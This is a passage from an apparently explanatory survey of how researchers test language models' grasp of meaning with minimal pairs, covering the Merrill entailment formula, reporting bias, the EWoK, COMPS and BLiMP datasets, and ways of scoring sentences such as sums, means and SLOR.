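p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y))

Here w is what the writer believes, i is the information that y gives a reader who has already read x, and c is the effort of writing y, which might be measured by its length. ∝ means "is proportional to". For a sentence that adds nothing, i is zero, and a sentence the writer believes is false has a probability of zero.

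Suppose a text begins "I have two cats". A writer who tries to be consistent and informative won't continue with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, and is unlikely to continue with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a better continuation because it tells the reader something new without contradicting the first sentence.

A low probability alone can't identify entailment, since a sentence may be improbable just because it is long. The test corrects for this by comparing y after x with y after itself:

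E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The $ sign marks the end of the text. The first two terms measure how probable it is that the writer continues with y after x, compared with stopping there. The last two terms subtract the same quantity for y after y. A repeated sentence never adds information, so this quantity is the baseline for a completely redundant y. If x entails y, y is just as redundant after x. The information terms vanish, both p(xy)/p(x$) and p(yy)/p(y$) equal exp(c($) − c(y)), and the score is zero.

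Suppose that writers have a 1 in 10 chance of stopping after any sentence and a 1 in 100,000 chance of immediately repeating it. After "I have two cats", the redundant sentence "I have a cat" also has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so it scores 0. If "One is orange" has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is 100 times as probable as the redundant sentence and scores 2 in base-10 logarithms. If "I don't have a cat" has a probability of one in a billion, it scores −4. Contradictions score below zero, and entailed sentences score zero. Most sentences with new information score above zero, but those that nearly contradict the first sentence can also score about zero, according to an erratum to the proof.

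Merrill and colleagues also proved, more generally, that text probabilities determine any relation between meanings that affects the probability of at least some text. But the proof doesn't give a formula for finding the relation, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

A perfect model is also a very strong assumption. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text someone would need to run the entailment test by counting sentences. Four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require some ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had. A language model can do better than counting because it also assigns probabilities to sentences it has never seen. However, the formula depends on p(yy), the probability of the same sentence appearing twice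 in a row, and people repeat sentences this way so rarely that training does little to make a model's estimate of this probability accurate. In 2022 Merrill and colleagues showed only that the test worked better than chance for very simple models trained on an artificial language with seven utterances. They doubted that it would work for the large models of the time.

### The test on real models

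The formula did detect entailment, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 (2023), using four general collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment and smaller sets for particular constructions. On the general collections, the scores separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance, although the two groups overlapped. But the entailed sentences scored higher, whereas the theory predicts higher scores for sentences that add new information.

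Contradictions could produce a pattern like this, since they should score lowest. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them and found much the same result. They also trained a small classifier to predict entailment from the four log probabilities. The weights it learned mostly had the opposite signs to those in the formula.

The results support the claim that models learn how writing depends on meaning. On the general collections, models that were better at predicting text also separated the pairs better, and one model improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training. But the theory of how meaning affects writing was wrong for most of the pairs. It was right only for some constructions, most clearly sentences with "and" and "or".

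The theory assumes that writers avoid redundancy, so Merrill and colleagues measured how often writers are redundant. They took passages of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and online answers, and looked for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They kept only the cases that two classifiers agreed on, then removed mistakes by hand. The share of redundant sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections.

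Suppose a writer could always replace a redundant sentence with another of the same length that conveys 10 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The theory's formula for the writer's choices is exponential, so the redundant sentence should be e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable than the alternative. This limits its probability to about 1 in 22,000, which Merrill and colleagues round to 1 in 100,000. Even with a limit of 1 in 22,000, writers were redundant about 50 to 400 times as often as predicted.

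About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something, as when a reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer described several faults in a plate of oysters and then reported being "fairly disappointed" in them.

Writers might repeat themselves in case readers miss something. Merrill and colleagues worked out that if this caused the reversal, repeating the first sentence several times in the formula should restore the original direction. It didn't, and the reversed test worked slightly better. They think explanations are a more promising answer. A conclusion may be easier to write or understand after the reasons for it, which would make entailed sentences more probable after x than the theory allows. This doesn't explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

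Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal could also come from systematic errors in the models' probability estimates. Models of this type tend to copy earlier text, and an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, which might be enough to raise its probability. The comparison Merrill and colleagues made with a sentence-length baseline doesn't rule this out.

The original formula would have scored most of these models below chance, and researchers might have concluded that the models had learned nothing about entailment. So it is risky to derive the expected direction of an effect from a theory of how people write. Researchers can check the direction against labelled examples before they interpret the scores.

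### What writers leave out

Writers tend to leave out what readers already know, a tendency called reporting bias. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out, for example, that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". Everybody breathes, so writers rarely have a reason to mention it. Similarly, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) reports that "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", presumably because people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual.

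Writers mention the rarer event more often, which is a direct problem for tests of plausibility. A model that had learned the text perfectly would also give the message about that event a higher probability. If it gave "green" a higher probability than "yellow" after "She ate a", it might still encode the fact that most bananas are yellow.

Kamath and colleagues measured the effect in image captions, where it is possible to check what the writer left out. They searched four collections for words that express spatial relations, numbers, negation or time, such as "left of" and "before". Then they read 100 examples of each kind from each collection to estimate how often the words really described something in the picture. ("Right of way", for instance, doesn't describe a position.)

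| Collection of captions | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO, captions by paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the LAION captions. Kamath and colleagues explain the low figures with Grice's principles. Someone who sees a cat beside a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters. People also rarely mention what a picture doesn't contain.

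They then gave multiple-choice tests of the four skills to models that process both images and text. The open models scored on average 54 percentage points lower than people. Larger models and more captions didn't solve the problem, since the additional captions left out the same things. Changing the annotators' instructions helped. For the same pictures, the instructions used for the LLaVA and Molmo data produced two to three times as many mentions of numbers and positions as the COCO instructions.

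The tested models include several from 2022 to 2024, so the gap of 54 points doesn't describe the best current systems. Captions are also unusually terse, while the books and web pages used to train language models include many passages that describe positions and quantities. The finding most likely to last is that more text of the same kind doesn't remove reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues note that for common-sense facts about things like breathing, researchers overcame the problem by collecting text that deliberately states the obvious.

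Writers also leave out whatever the situation makes clear. In Mandarin, someone who has just had dinner with a friend can ask "Have chewing gum?" without the word for "you". Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use such cases to calculate an upper limit on how well any system can recover the intended meaning from an utterance alone. They start from this identity:

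H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H measures uncertainty in bits, M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context, which covers both the situation and the earlier conversation. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the utterance. On the right, the first term is the part that remains for someone who also knows the context, and the second, I, is the part that the context resolves. If the missing pronoun is equally likely to be "you" or "she", the utterance leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the situation settles which pronoun is meant, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, which no amount of training can recover from the utterance alone.

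Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, 20% of which had a missing pronoun. They trained a classifier to recover the pronoun from the hidden states of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The calculated limit was about 94% accuracy. A rule that copied the pronoun if present and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. The models, including those trained on images as well as text, did hardly any better than the rule.

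The models barely improved on the simple rule, although there was room for nine more percentage points. This is more informative than the fact that they stayed below the limit, which a theorem guarantees. Larger models might get closer. The restriction to single lines also matters, because a model that reads a whole script has the earlier dialogue as context. Minimal pairs, however, usually present sentences in isolation, so a test whose right answer depends on a situation the sentences don't describe may be impossible to pass, however much the model has learned.

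### Training models on altered text

If writing carries some information about meaning, removing patterns from the training text should show which ones carry it. Zhu and colleagues did this to study how models learn verbs. Verbs pose a problem for children because many don't describe anything visible. A parent may say "Let's see if Granny's home!" while reaching for the phone. In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children also use grammar to work out what verbs mean. A verb followed by a clause such as "if Granny's home" probably has to do with what people think or find out.

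A 1999 experiment with adults supports the idea that grammar is informative. Participants watched silent videos of mothers playing with their children and guessed which word the mother was saying at certain moments. They identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. When they saw only the grammatical structure around the verb, they identified about 52% of the verbs.

Zhu and colleagues trained small models on about ten million tokens of speech to children, in three versions of equal length. The original text included sentences such as "you can eat your supper when it's cooked". For one altered version, they kept the word order and the main verb but replaced the other content words, producing "you can eat your one when it's built". For the other, they kept all the words but shuffled them, as in "can when cooked eat it's your you supper".

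They tested one type of model on how often it chose the right verb for a gap. They tested the other type on pairs of sentences, one with its original verb and one with a different verb of similar frequency, such as "if you don't want a new mother you better be good" and the same sentence with "push" instead of "want". Both types of model did worst after training on shuffled text and best after training on the original text. On the sentence pairs, shuffling reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points for verbs about mental states, such as "want" and "think", but only 5 points for physical verbs, such as "push" and "eat".

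To check whether shuffling simply removes more information of every kind, Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with nouns, replacing the verbs, adjectives and adverbs around them. Replacing words harmed noun learning more than shuffling did, the reverse of the result for verbs. So the models seem to rely more on word order to learn verbs and more on neighbouring words to learn nouns, which resembles the pattern in people.

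Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, repeated the verb experiment with speech to children, conversations between adults, mostly published written English, and Wikipedia. They trained models on the same amount of text from each source and tested each model on 140,000 sentence pairs. Shuffling lowered accuracy more than replacing words did for all four sources. For speech to children, shuffling lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, from a starting level of 92.9%. The drop was about the same for adult conversation, 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for the other written text.

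These comparisons aren't entirely fair, because replacing words changed only about 10% of the words in the speech to children, whereas shuffling can disturb a whole sentence. Even after training on speech to children with no usable word order, the models got about 80% of the pairs right. Most of their advantage over guessing therefore didn't depend on learning word order, and could come from knowing which words occur together.

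Another weakness of the sentence pairs is that replacing a verb can make a sentence ungrammatical as well as odd. For example, replacing "want" with "listen" produced "if you don't listen a new mother". A model could assign this a lower probability because "listen" doesn't take a direct object, even if it encoded nothing else about listening. Swapping one noun for another usually leaves a sentence grammatical, as in "I'll buy you one down the turkey for ten cents", so the contrast between verbs and nouns may partly reflect this difference in the test sentences. The pairs can't separate a preference based on meaning from one based on grammar, even if, as Gleitman's supporters could reasonably argue, the kinds of object a verb takes help learners work out its meaning.

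The same uncertainty affects a finding about what models learn first. After one pass through the speech to children, Padovani and colleagues' models got almost 80% of the verb pairs right but less than 60% of the pairs testing subject-verb agreement. In the study of "let alone" and similar constructions, however, models learned form before meaning. The results don't necessarily conflict, since rejecting an unsuitable verb can be much easier than interpreting a rare construction.

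Padovani and colleagues also tested models on pairs from sources they hadn't been trained on. Accuracy was high only when the training text and the test sentences came from the same source. They take this as a sign that the models had learned how verbs are used in each kind of text, and that the high scores weren't an artefact of how the pairs were built. The result also limits what the scores show about meaning, because "sit" means much the same in a conversation with a child as it does in a novel. Each model was trained on only about ten million tokens, so some failures may come from words that were rare in its training text.

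## Building the test sentences

When Zhu and colleagues replaced "want" with "listen", they changed the sentence's grammar along with its meaning, so either change could explain a lower probability. Every test-sentence design keeps some properties the same and lets others vary. The table shows four designs applied to one claim, that helping people makes it easier for them to do what they want and hindering them makes it harder.

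| Design | Example (expected version first) | Same in both versions | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two nouns | The lifeguard helped the swimmer. / The swimmer helped the lifeguard. | All the words | Which noun comes first |
| Replace one word | Ana steadied the ladder to help Ben. / Ana steadied the ladder to hinder Ben. | The rest of the sentence | How common and how long the two words are |
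| Change the context | Ana steadies Ben's ladder. Ana is helping Ben. / Ana shakes Ben's ladder. Ana is helping Ben. | The target, "Ana is helping Ben" | How closely each context's words are related to the target's |
| Use invented words | To dax is to help and to fep is to hinder. Ana daxed Ben, which made his job easier. / The same text with "fepped" for "daxed" | The definitions and the ending | Which definition comes last |

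Swapping nouns controls vocabulary most tightly, and Kauf and colleagues used it for their laptop and nanny pairs. But it works only when each participant has a typical role. Lifeguards usually help swimmers, whereas neither usually hinders the other, so the same swap with "hindered" has no right answer. Even with "helped", the swap mainly tests what a model has learned about lifeguards.

Replacing one word tests the two verbs directly, but "help" is much more common than "hinder", so a model might give it the higher probability whatever Ana does to the ladder. The researcher can add a second item in which "hinder" is right, such as "Ana shook the ladder to hinder Ben". A model that always assigns a higher probability to "help" then gets one of the two items right, the score expected by chance.

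A model can't answer an item with invented words by recalling a memorised sentence, because nobody has written about daxing. It has to apply the definition to what Ana did. This makes the item harder, and a model that distinguishes "help" from "hinder" in ordinary sentences could still fail it because it handles definitions badly.

### One target in two contexts

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, used the third design to test everyday knowledge. Each item has two contexts and two targets. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in context C1 and right in context C2. Target T1 places the piano to the right of Ali, and T2 places it to the left. T1 fits only C1, and T2 fits only C2. The contexts form a minimal pair, and so do the targets. The model earns half a point for each of these inequalities that holds:

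log P(T1 | C1) > log P(T1 | C2)

log P(T2 | C2) > log P(T2 | C1)

Each line compares a target with itself. To see why this matters, split the target's log probability into two parts:

log P(T | C) = log P(T) + a(T, C)

The first part, log P(T), is the target's log probability without any context, which depends on how common its words are. The second, a(T, C), is how much the context raises or lowers it. Subtracting the value for C2 from the value for C1 cancels log P(T) and leaves only the difference between the two contexts' effects.

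Some made-up probabilities for the ladder item, in chances per million, show the difference this makes:

| Target | After "Ana steadies Ben's ladder" | After "Ana shakes Ben's ladder" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is helping Ben | 400 | 50 |
| Ana is hindering Ben | 1 | 5 |

After Ana shakes the ladder, "helping" is still ten times as probable as "hindering" because it is the more common word. A researcher who compared the two targets in that context would mark the model wrong. Comparing each target across the contexts gives the right answer both times, since "helping" is eight times as probable after the first context as after the second, and "hindering" is five times as probable after the second as after the first.

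The second target guards against a different problem, which is that one context might make almost any sentence about Ana and Ben more probable. The model would then get the first comparison right and the second wrong, and score 50%. Any fixed preference for one context gives the same score.

Associations between particular words don't cancel. "Steadies" may occur near "helping" more often than "shakes" does. Ivanova and colleagues checked for this with a simple program that adds up word vectors and ignores word order. It scored 39%, which is below chance, probably because it gives equal scores to two contexts that differ only in the order of the names, and a tie counts as a failure. Still, the language models tended to do better on the parts of the dataset where this program did better, while people showed no such tendency. Some of the models' success may therefore come from associations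 between words.

### What EWoK found

The dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Ivanova and colleagues wrote roughly 880 templates with slots for names, objects and places, and filled each template in five ways to make five versions of the dataset. Some slots can take only certain fillers. For example, an object that "bounced off" something has to be able to bounce.

The researchers tested 20 open models with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3. They also had 1,262 people rate how much sense a context and a target made together, from 1 to 5, for a total of 12,480 measurements. Nobody saw more than one of the four combinations in an item. The best model, a version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, and people scored 95%.

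| Domain | Example of what an item contrasts | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being polite or rude; respecting or insulting | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Social properties | Dependable or not; trustworthy or untrustworthy | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| Material dynamics | Fabric or liquid; folding or pouring | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| Social relations | Who pays whose salary; who is the boss | 76% | 86% | 99% |
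| Quantitative properties | Needing more or not; not enough or enough | 73% | 82% | 99% |
| Physical dynamics | Rotating or not; rolling or sliding | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| Agent properties | Which thing someone likes less; which they prefer | 68% | 78% | 98% |
| Physical interactions | Dropped or lifted; moving toward or away from the ground | 67% | 76% | 91% |
| Material properties | See-through or not; transparent or opaque | 67% | 76% | 92% |
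| Physical relations | Which object takes up more space; which is bigger | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Spatial relations | Left or right of something | 62% | 75% | 96% |

The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, where they also fell furthest behind people. This fits the reporting bias described earlier, since writers rarely mention where things are. The domains also differ in sentence length, word frequency and type of contrast, but the domain still made a difference when Ivanova and colleagues controlled for these factors statistically.

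In the physical dynamics domain, phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on text written by other language models, did better than people. The domain has only 75 items, built from about 15 templates, so the result may not extend to other sentences about motion.

Changing the names and objects shifted the accuracy of phi-1.5 and phi-2 by about 7 percentage points between versions of the dataset, even though it should not affect the answers. People's accuracy varied by about 2 points. A difference of a few points between two models on one version could therefore come from the choice of names and objects.

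Researchers also use EWoK in the BabyLM challenge, where participants train small models on at most 100 million words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports near-chance scores for both its own models and the challenge's baseline. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary measure for such models because it appears to be noisier than other measures. These results come from very small models, and the 80% result dates from 2024, so neither indicates how well the largest current models perform.

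### Invented animals

Someone who learns that Luna is a cat can conclude that Luna has a tail. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether language models make this kind of inference about invented animals.

The basic pairs use real concepts, as in "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". The test compares the probability of "can fly" after each animal, so the frequency of the phrase cancels out, as in EWoK. The right answers come from a study in which 123 people listed the properties of everyday things. These lists had large gaps because people leave out the obvious even when asked to describe something. For example, participants mentioned breathing for only 6 of 152 animals. Researchers had to complete the lists by hand.

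The dataset has 49,280 pairs covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. Misra and colleagues chose some of the wrong concepts at random and others for their similarity to the right one. For example, they paired the zebra, which has stripes, with a randomly chosen bat, and with a horse, a deer and a giraffe, which are similar to it in different ways. The best of 22 models scored at most 76% when the wrong concept was similar to the right one, while the worst scored 71% when the wrong concept was random. A test that uses only unrelated wrong answers can therefore make a model's knowledge look more precise than it is.

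Misra and colleagues also counted how often a model was right against all four wrong concepts. The best model managed this 53% of the time, well above the 6.25%, or (1/2)⁴, expected from guessing. The score expected from guessing depends on the test's format. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test that gives equal weight to a set of four-choice questions and a set of two-choice questions, so guessing scores 37.5%.

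The invented words appear in further versions of the animal pairs. Here are the four versions, with the average accuracy of the 22 models:

| Version | Example with the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real animal | A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented animal | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2% |
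| Distractor in the middle | The same sentences, with the one about the dax second | 47.2% |

In the last two versions, the wrong answer is that a dax can fly. Both answers follow the same two sentences, so the model can't succeed just because "robin" and "fly" often occur together. Accuracy fell most when the distractor came in the middle, though it fell in both versions. GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters, scored about 26 points below chance.

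A preference for whichever invented word came last could cause this pattern. It would lead to the right answer when the distractor comes first and the wrong one when the distractor comes in the middle. Averaging the two versions cancels the preference and leaves an accuracy of about 53%, barely above chance. Testing only one order would have given a score that was too high or too low.

The 68.9% for invented animals also overstates how well the models extended properties to new animals. When a model got the pair with real animals wrong, it still got the matching invented pair right 41% of the time. In those cases, it can't have extended a property from the robin to the wug, because it didn't assign that property to the robin. Misra and colleagues therefore also reported results for only the items where the model got the real pair right.

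Models may have seen the word "wug" before, because psychologists have used it since 1958, usually for a bird-like creature. Misra and colleagues repeated the test with randomly generated words, and the models' preferences stayed the same 80% of the time. They didn't test people on any of the pairs, so the study leaves open whether the distractors would also mislead human readers. All 22 models date from 2021 or earlier. On a small sample of items, GPT-3 also fell below chance when the distractor was in the middle.

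### Quantifiers and "ever"

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the sentence pairs in *BLiMP* by filling templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. They labelled each entry with its grammatical and semantic features so that a program could pick, for example, a plural noun or a verb that takes an object. Eleven of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs depend partly on meaning.

Seven of these sets test words such as "ever", which need a negative or otherwise suitable context. For example, "Only Bill would ever complain" is acceptable, but changing "only" to "even" makes it unacceptable. The other four sets test quantifiers. "No man has revealed more than five forks" is acceptable, but becomes unacceptable if "more than" is changed to "at least". Unlike the pairs in EWoK and COMPS, these aren't semantic minimal pairs in the sense used here, because one sentence in each pair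 is ill-formed.

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people choose between the sentences in five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed with it 88.6% of the time. The second figure is fairer to compare with a model's accuracy, since a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

| Sets | GPT-2 | Individual people |
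|---|---|---|
| "Ever" and similar words | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| All of BLiMP | 81.5% | 88.6% |

The averages hide large differences between sets. In one set, the acceptable sentence has "not ever", as in "Those banks had not ever lied", and the other has "really ever". A simple program that only counts sequences of up to five words got 93% of these right. In a harder set, both sentences contain "not", but it applies to the part of the sentence with "ever" in only one of them. The program got 45% of these right, GPT-2 got 95%, and people got 81%. Only the harder set gives evidence that a model is sensitive to what "not" applies to.

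GPT-2 scored lowest, at 24%, on pairs such as "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" and "There is each book disturbing Margaret". The first sentence is meant to be the acceptable one, but people chose the intended sentence in such pairs only 76% of the time. The first sentence is also oddly worded, while "There is" is a very common way to begin a sentence. The low score may reflect the wording more than any failure to learn about "each".

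*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated all 67 sets with controlled word frequencies and tested newer models. With common words, seven base models scored between 75.7% and 78.6%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored highest. Their scores were 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with rare words, which occur about 16 to 160 times per billion words. The typical drop was 2.8 points on the semantic sets and about the same on the syntactic sets, but scores didn't drop on the sets for agreement and other word forms. The sentences are new, so these scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's.

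### Nonsense and wrong labels

Templates can produce sentences nobody would write. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) found "the lie on the foot is flat", with "lie" as a noun, in a test modelled on BLiMP. BLiMP itself includes "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that such oddities are harmless because they affect both sentences in a pair equally. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility might interact with the contrast under test, and cite evidence that it can influence human judgements of this kind. The objection is stronger for tests of meaning, since plausibility is often what the researcher wants to measure.

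Other tests start from real sentences. *RuBLiMP* (2024), for Russian, takes sentences from natural texts and alters them by rule. *TatBLiMP* (2026), for Tatar, combines sentences from literature with adapted and hand-written ones, and makes the faulty versions resemble mistakes that speakers make. The drawback is that a model may have seen a published original during training but not the altered copy.

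Fillers can also make a label wrong. In EWoK, one item treats it as plausible that Chao can't see a cooler because the cooler is inside a car. That inference holds for small objects in closed containers, but a cooler is large and cars have windows.

Researchers can find such items by having several people judge each one. A disagreement between their judgments and the original label is a reason to recheck the item, though the people may be wrong. For example, many of EWoK's participants accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of Chao once Chao turns around. Ivanova and colleagues kept the original labels in such cases.

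Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, looked at the 348 BLiMP pairs with published human judgements. In 19 of them, no more than half the judges chose the intended sentence. For example, only half chose the intended "James is pleasant to flee from" over "James is apt to flee from".

They also tested whether language models could replace the judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna agreed with the human majority about which sentence was better in about 94% to 95% of the pairs. But they found only 9% to 20% of the 19 pairs whose labels people didn't support, compared with 47% for a single human judge. The percentages for those 19 pairs are rough because there were so few of them.

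The models' false alarms, where they flag valid pairs as faulty, are a bigger problem. Tang and Qu looked at pairs whose labels people supported, both in English and in a larger Quebec French set. Ten smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged as faulty than on the rest. Deleting the flagged pairs would raise the tested models' scores by removing many valid pairs that they fail. A language model can still help by picking out pairs for people to check.

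### Likely endings, token counts and memorised items

A model can sometimes pick the right ending without using the context. Suppose every item in a test describes a kind act and then offers "Ana is helping Ben" and "Ana is hindering Ben". A model that prefers "helping" because it is more common would score 100%. To detect this, researchers delete the contexts and run the test again. The score should fall to chance. If it stays at 80%, the model can identify many of the right answers from the endings alone. Making each ending right in half the items removes this advantage from the total score, but a model can still get individual items right without the context. EWoK's scoring avoids the problem altogether because it compares the same target in two contexts, so the target's probability without context is the same on both sides.

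Differing token counts cause a related problem. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that splitting the same string into two tokens instead of one reliably lowers its log probability. If a model keeps "helping" whole but splits "hindering" in two, the split lowers the log probability of "hindering" for a reason unrelated to its meaning. Matching the number of words isn't enough to prevent this, and BLiMP instead matches its sentences by the number of entries from its own vocabulary, where "visit" and "drop by" each count as one. Researchers should count the tokens separately for every model, because models split words differently, and then replace the unequal pairs or use a score that corrects for length.

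Testing an untrained model is another easy check. The model has learned nothing, so any score away from chance comes from the items or the scoring. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes an object-tracking test on which untrained models scored about 42%, far above chance, because the scoring interacted with the length and frequency of the answers. An apparent gain of 17 points early in training was an artefact of the same kind. On a sound two-choice test, the untrained models scored between 49% and 51%.

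Finally, the test items may be in the training data, in which case a model could recall the sentence "Ana is helping Ben" along with its context. Ivanova and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring users to request access to EWoK, putting the templates in password-protected files and asking anyone who trains on the items to report it. These measures make accidental training on the items less likely but don't reveal whether it has happened. If the training text is public, the researcher can search it for the items. Otherwise, the researcher can fill the same templates with new names and objects, or with nonsense words such as "florp", and see whether the score drops. Since changes of filler that shouldn't affect the answer shifted some models' scores by 7 points, only a larger drop would be good evidence of memorisation.

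## Turning model output into a score

A language model computes a log probability for each token, and the researcher has to combine these into one score per sentence. Suppose sentence A has three tokens with log probabilities −2, −3 and −4, and sentence B has four, with −2, −3, −1.5 and −4. A has the higher sum (−9 against −10.5), but B has the higher mean (−2.625 against −3). If A is the plausible sentence, the model is right when sentences are scored by the sum but wrong when they are scored by the mean.

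Some test designs avoid this problem. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same tokens, so corrections for length or word frequency change both scores equally. The same is true when a test compares one target in two contexts, as EWoK does. The choice of score matters when the sentences contain different words.

### The critical word or the whole sentence

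Scoring the critical word alone is enough when it comes last, but if more text follows, the result can differ from that for the whole sentence. For "Ana steadied the ladder to help Ben" and the same sentence with "hinder", the difference between the sentences' log probabilities has two parts:

[log P("help" | start) − log P("hinder" | start)] + [log P("Ben" | start + "help") − log P("Ben" | start + "hinder")]

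The second part depends on how predictable "Ben" is after each verb, which has little to do with the ladder. But later words sometimes contain the evidence. In "Ana helped Ben by shaking his ladder", nothing is odd until "shaking", so scoring "helped" alone would miss the problem. A reasonable default is to score everything from the first difference to the point where the meaning is settled. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, a 2024 study of a rare English construction, scores the whole construction given the words before it and leaves out the words after it.

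A word's probability can be calculated by multiplying its tokens' probabilities, but the result needs correcting when one word begins another. If a tokeniser splits "carpet" into "car" and "pet", the calculated probability of "carpet" can never exceed that of "car", because the token "car" begins both words. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, avoid this by also multiplying by the probability that a space comes next. If the token "car" has a probability of 0.02 and the probability of a space after it is 0.5, the word "car" has a probability of 0.01.

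A model needs some earlier text to predict a sentence's first token, so researchers usually put a special start marker before the sentence. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) left the first token out of the score for the Pythia models, whose training text had no such marker. This discards information unless both sentences begin with the same token.

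### Sum or mean

An extra token lowers the sum, but it raises the mean if it is more predictable than the average of the other tokens. Sentence B is sentence A with an extra token whose log probability is −1.5, above A's mean of −3.

The mean can therefore give a word a higher score just because it is split into several tokens. Suppose one word is a single token with a log probability of −6, and another consists of two tokens with log probabilities of −5.5 and −0.5. The sums are equal, but the means are −6 and −3. This can easily happen because the second half of a split word is often predictable from the first.

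The sum is easier to interpret than the mean, because Hu and colleagues' equation relates a sentence's probability to the probability of its message without dividing by length. The sum is the better score when token counts match, and the mean is a practical correction when they can't be matched.

### Subtracting word frequency

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for rare words as well as for length:

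SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log Pu(s)] / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and Pu(s) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, ignoring context. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) explains the idea with two equally fluent sentences, one about France and one about Tuvalu. The second shouldn't count as less fluent just because the name "Tuvalu" is rarer in text.

Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the text before it. For a single token w, this is

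PMI(w; context) = log P(w | context) − log P(w)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much a context changes a word's probability relative to the word's overall frequency. EWoK's scoring also isolates the effect of context, but it does so by comparing two contexts. Suppose that after a passage about Ana shaking Ben's ladder, "helping" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "hindering" 1 in 5,000. If their overall frequencies are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the context makes "helping" 10 times as probable and "hindering" 200 times as probable. "Hindering" therefore has the higher PMI, even though "helping" is more probable in this context.

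The frequencies should come from the model's training text, split into tokens by the model's own tokeniser. When the training text isn't public, researchers need a substitute. Hu and colleagues counted tokens in a large sample of web text, while *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) used word counts from Wikipedia. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated the frequencies for one family of models from the output of the largest model they tested in that family.

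Subtracting frequency can also remove something the researcher wants to measure. "Tuvalu" is rare partly because people seldom write about the country, so its frequency reflects which messages are common as well as how people word them. How common a message is doesn't matter in a test of fluency, but it may matter in a test of how plausible an event is.

### How much to correct

SLOR subtracts the full frequency term for every model. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether that is too much by letting the data determine the size of each correction:

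score = (p − βu + γ) / n

Here p is the sentence's log probability and u is the sum of its tokens' log frequencies. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β and γ separately for each Pythia and OPT model, using people's acceptability ratings of 1,450 English sentences.

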